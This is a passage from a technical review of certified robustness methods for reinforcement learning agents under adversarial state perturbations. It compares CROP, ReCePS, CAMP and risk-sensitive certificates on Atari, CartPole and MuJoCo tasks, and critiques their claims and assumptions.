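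The other version searches a tree of possible runs, like the searches for an Atari agent's worst-case return. The per-state bounds limit which actions an adversary could cause, and the search explores the runs that follow from those actions. It produces an absolute lower bound on the return instead of a bound on an average.

CROP compared nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a highway driving task. RADIAL had the strongest certificates on Freeway. In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell periodically during a game, so some moments are much easier to attack than others. Policy smoothing accounts for this by letting the adversary save its budget for the weakest moments, instead of fixing the budget for every step.

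Both the radius and the search require a finite list of actions. Torques vary continuously, so neither method can certify them, and unchanged-action certificates can't for the same reason.

### ReCePS: the worst distribution of episodes

ReCePS (reward certification for policy smoothing; Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the success probabilities with an optimisation problem. Let p be the distribution of noisy episodes without an adversary and q the distribution under attack. An f-divergence measures how far apart they are by averaging a convex function f of the ratio q/p over episodes from p. ReCePS calculates the largest divergence D that the adversary's budget allows, then searches for the lowest average return of any distribution within D of p.

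Searching over all distributions is impossible, but duality reduces the problem to a search over two numbers, ν and η:

certified return = max over ν > 0 and η of ν × {η − E[f\*(η + D − J/ν)]}

Here J is the return of a noisy episode without an adversary, and f\*(x) is the largest value of xy − f(y) over all y > 0. The tester needs only a list of returns, so ReCePS is a black-box method, like policy smoothing. Mu and colleagues used 1,000 episodes to choose ν and η and 10,000 more to compute the bound at 99% confidence.

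On CartPole and Freeway, their certified returns were higher than those from Kumar and colleagues' method, particularly on Freeway and at larger budgets. The advantage shrank as the noise increased. They argue that their bound is tighter in theory, but that can't be true with unlimited episodes. For a known distribution of noisy returns, Kumar and colleagues' bound is the exact worst case over all environments, because a game in which one noisy number determines the entire return attains it at every threshold at once. Any improvement must come from how the two methods handle a limited number of episodes or thresholds.

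ReCePS also covers budgets on the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Policy smoothing already covers these, since the Euclidean length of a perturbation is never greater than its ℓ1 norm. An ℓ1 budget is even less convenient for MuJoCo, because moving all 11 Hopper coordinates by 0.075 for 1,000 steps adds up to 825. A more distinctive extension covers an adversary that replaces a limited number of the agent's actions. Mu and colleagues tested it on CartPole, which has two actions.

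### CAMP: training for a larger certificate

Until recently, researchers prepared agents for policy smoothing just by adding noise during training. This teaches an agent to earn reward despite the noise but doesn't directly optimise for a strong certificate. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) address this in *CAMP in the Odyssey* with certified-radius-maximising policy training (CAMP).

They start from a per-step radius with the same form as CROP's, which grows with the gap between the two highest Q-values. CAMP therefore adds a penalty on small gaps:

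λ × max(0, η − gap)

The weight λ is a constant, and η is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current batch. Adding the penalty directly to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate the Q-values. SA-DQN's fixed-gap requirement had caused a similar problem on Freeway.

CAMP separates the two aims by using two networks. A reference network learns Q-values from noisy observations in the usual way. The primary network learns to imitate the reference network's preferences among actions while the penalty widens the primary network's gaps. On the Atari games, the reference network trains fully first. The primary network then starts as a copy of it and trains for another million steps.

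The theorem behind the per-step radius assumes an optimal policy, which the trained network only approximates. This approximation doesn't weaken the final certificate, because Wang and colleagues use the radius only to design the training loss. They then certify the trained agent by policy smoothing with 10,000 episodes.

The experiments compared CAMP with training on noise alone. The noise levels and budgets below are in each task's own units, with Atari pixels scaled between 0 and 1.

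| Task | Actions | Noise σ | Improvement in certified return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, one frame | 2 | 0.2 to 1.0 | at every noise level, clearest for budgets of 0.2 to 0.8 |
| CartPole, five frames | 2 | 0.2 to 1.0 | up to double, at σ = 0.4 and budgets of 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Highway | 4 | 0.4 to 2.0 | large at every noise level |
| Pong, one point | 6 | 0.05 and 0.1 | small, clearest for budgets of 0.04 to 0.25 |
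| Freeway | 3 | 0.05 and 0.1 | small, clearest for budgets of 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Bank Heist | 18 | 0.05 and 0.1 | small, clearest for budgets up to 0.30 |

Without noise, CAMP's agents performed almost as well as ordinary ones. They scored 195.8 on five-frame CartPole, compared with 199.5 for ordinary agents, and matched them on Freeway. Training took about twice as long on most tasks. On one-point Pong, for example, it took 28 hours instead of 13 on one graphics card.

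Wang and colleagues also recorded the smallest gap between the top two Q-values across 10,000 CartPole episodes, arguing that this gap determines worst-case robustness. The smallest gap was 0 for agents trained with noise alone and at most 0.0002 for CAMP agents. A gap that small protects against almost no perturbation, so CAMP probably works by widening the gaps at more typical steps. This is enough for policy smoothing, which doesn't require every action to be robust.

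Doubling the certified return would not make the MuJoCo certificates in the table of budgets adequate. With τ/σ fixed, even perfect training can't raise P above the limit set by the number of episodes. CAMP could help by producing a policy that still works with more noise, but it supports only discrete actions. Torques are continuous, so there is no runner-up action from which to measure a gap.

### Certificates for cautious agents

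The expected return hides how often an agent does very badly. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang extend ReCePS to a measure that penalises such outcomes:

(1/β) × ln E[exp(βJ)]

where J is the return and β is negative for a cautious agent. This is roughly the average return plus β/2 times its variance. A normally distributed return with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 is worth 90 at β = −0.2.

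They trained agents with different values of β and certified them on CartPole, Lunar Lander and a maintenance problem, in which an agent decides when to repair a machine that gradually wears out. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on CartPole, 0.05 on Lunar Lander and 0.5 on the maintenance problem. Cautious training generally raised the certified return, especially at larger budgets, even when they certified the ordinary expected return. On Lunar Lander, the certificates improved as β fell from −0.3 to −0.7 but got worse at −0.8.

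The maintenance problem suggests why. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and a cautious agent sets that threshold lower. It then chooses to repair over a wider range of readings, so a false reading is less likely to change its decision. An extremely cautious agent repairs too early and wastes money. CAMP had already strengthened return certificates through training in 2025, although Li, Panda and Xiang describe their work as the first to do so.

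Their derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first state. They justify this by noting that an early perturbation affects everything that follows. That reason isn't enough by itself, because an adversary could do more harm by waiting. They also cite Kumar and colleagues, who prove that a first-step attack covers the worst case. Mu and colleagues make the same assumption in ReCePS.

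For Euclidean budgets, Kumar and colleagues' proof limits how much any adversary can change the probability of any event in an episode. This also limits the divergence between attacked and unattacked episodes, so the risk-sensitive certificates remain valid against attacks at every step. They also hold for ℓ1 budgets, because these are at least as strict as Euclidean ones.

The assumption does matter for other budgets. Li, Panda and Xiang state their framework for any ℓp norm with finite p ≥ 1. When p is greater than 2, spreading a fixed ℓp budget over T steps increases its Euclidean length by a factor of up to T^(1/2 − 1/p). Over 1,000 steps, this factor is 5.6 for p = 4 and approaches 32 as p grows. A certificate based only on the first step would miss that increase. Their experiments use only p = 1 and p = 2, so the problem doesn't affect the certificates they computed, but it would affect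 an attempt to approximate MuJoCo's per-coordinate budget with a large p.

### What noise can certify for continuous actions

The policy smoothing theorem does not require discrete actions. Kumar and colleagues certified only one task with continuous actions, Mountain Car. The agent observes the car's position and velocity over five frames and chooses one acceleration. They removed the usual penalty for fuel use, so the reward is 1 if the car reaches the top within 999 steps and 0 otherwise. The certificate requires no model of the physics and covers nearly as many steps as a full MuJoCo episode.

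This is still far from a certificate for Hopper. The budget covers the whole episode, so at any fixed τ the average perturbation per step becomes very small. The car also can't fall over, so it may lose time to a bad action but can try again, whereas a hopping robot may fall and be unable to recover.

Random noise can also give a bounded-action certificate for a torque. The theorem applies to the probability that the noisy policy's torque is below a given value, so it limits how far an attack can move the median torque. On Hopper, a per-coordinate budget of 0.075 allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 0.25 at a single step. With σ = 0.2, the median torque under attack must stay between the 11th and 89th percentiles of the noisy policy's torques without an attack. This limit could be useful if the policy's torques vary little under noise, but like other per-step certificates,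 it doesn't bound the return.

*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) trains two kinds of smoothed agents, S-DQN for discrete actions and S-PPO for continuous ones. Earlier smoothed agents had low returns even without an attack. Tests had also overestimated their robustness, so the paper introduces an attack designed for smoothed agents. Under the strongest attack, S-PPO earned 1.80 times as much reward as the best earlier smoothed agents and 1.58 times as much as the best robust agents without smoothing. For S-DQN, the figures were 2.52 and 2.70.

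These multiples come from measured rewards, not guaranteed ones. They show that noise needn't ruin a policy for continuous control, which matters for any future certificate. Sun, Gao and Weng also derive robustness certificates for both agents. However, a return certificate for S-PPO that relied only on Gaussian noise would need as much noise as the table of budgets lists, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem is already tight.

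### Is the adversary weaker than CAROL's?

Yang and colleagues call CAROL the first reinforcement learning framework with certifiable guarantees for whole episodes, although policy smoothing had certified whole-episode returns two years earlier. Their claim is easier to defend if policy smoothing's adversary is considered weaker.

An adversary limited by τ is much weaker than one limited by ε at the same value. With ε = 0.05, the adversary can disturb every coordinate by up to 0.05 at every step of the episode. If τ = 0.05, it can make no further disturbances after changing a single coordinate by 0.05 once. Comparing certificates for ε and τ as if they were the same quantity would make policy smoothing look far better than it is.

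But neither adversary is weaker in every respect. The policy-smoothing adversary can concentrate its budget on a critical moment, which a per-step limit prevents. A smoothing certificate for a budget of τ = ε√(dT) covers every attack that the per-step adversary could carry out, including attacks that react to the agent's behaviour. Whether smoothing can certify that budget depends on how much noise the agent can tolerate.

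CAROL's bounds depend on a learned model, whereas policy smoothing tests the agent in the simulator. The smoothing certificate holds with 95% confidence, and only for the noisy agent and the starting conditions the tester sampled from.

Policy smoothing may even be the stronger method at CAROL's budget of 1/255. Over the horizons at which CAROL's certificates failed, policy smoothing would need noise of only 0.03 standard deviations on HalfCheetah (20 steps) and 0.06 on Ant (10 steps). Over a full episode, it would need 0.23 on HalfCheetah and 0.59 on Ant, and the certificate would be useful only if the policies still ran well with that much noise.
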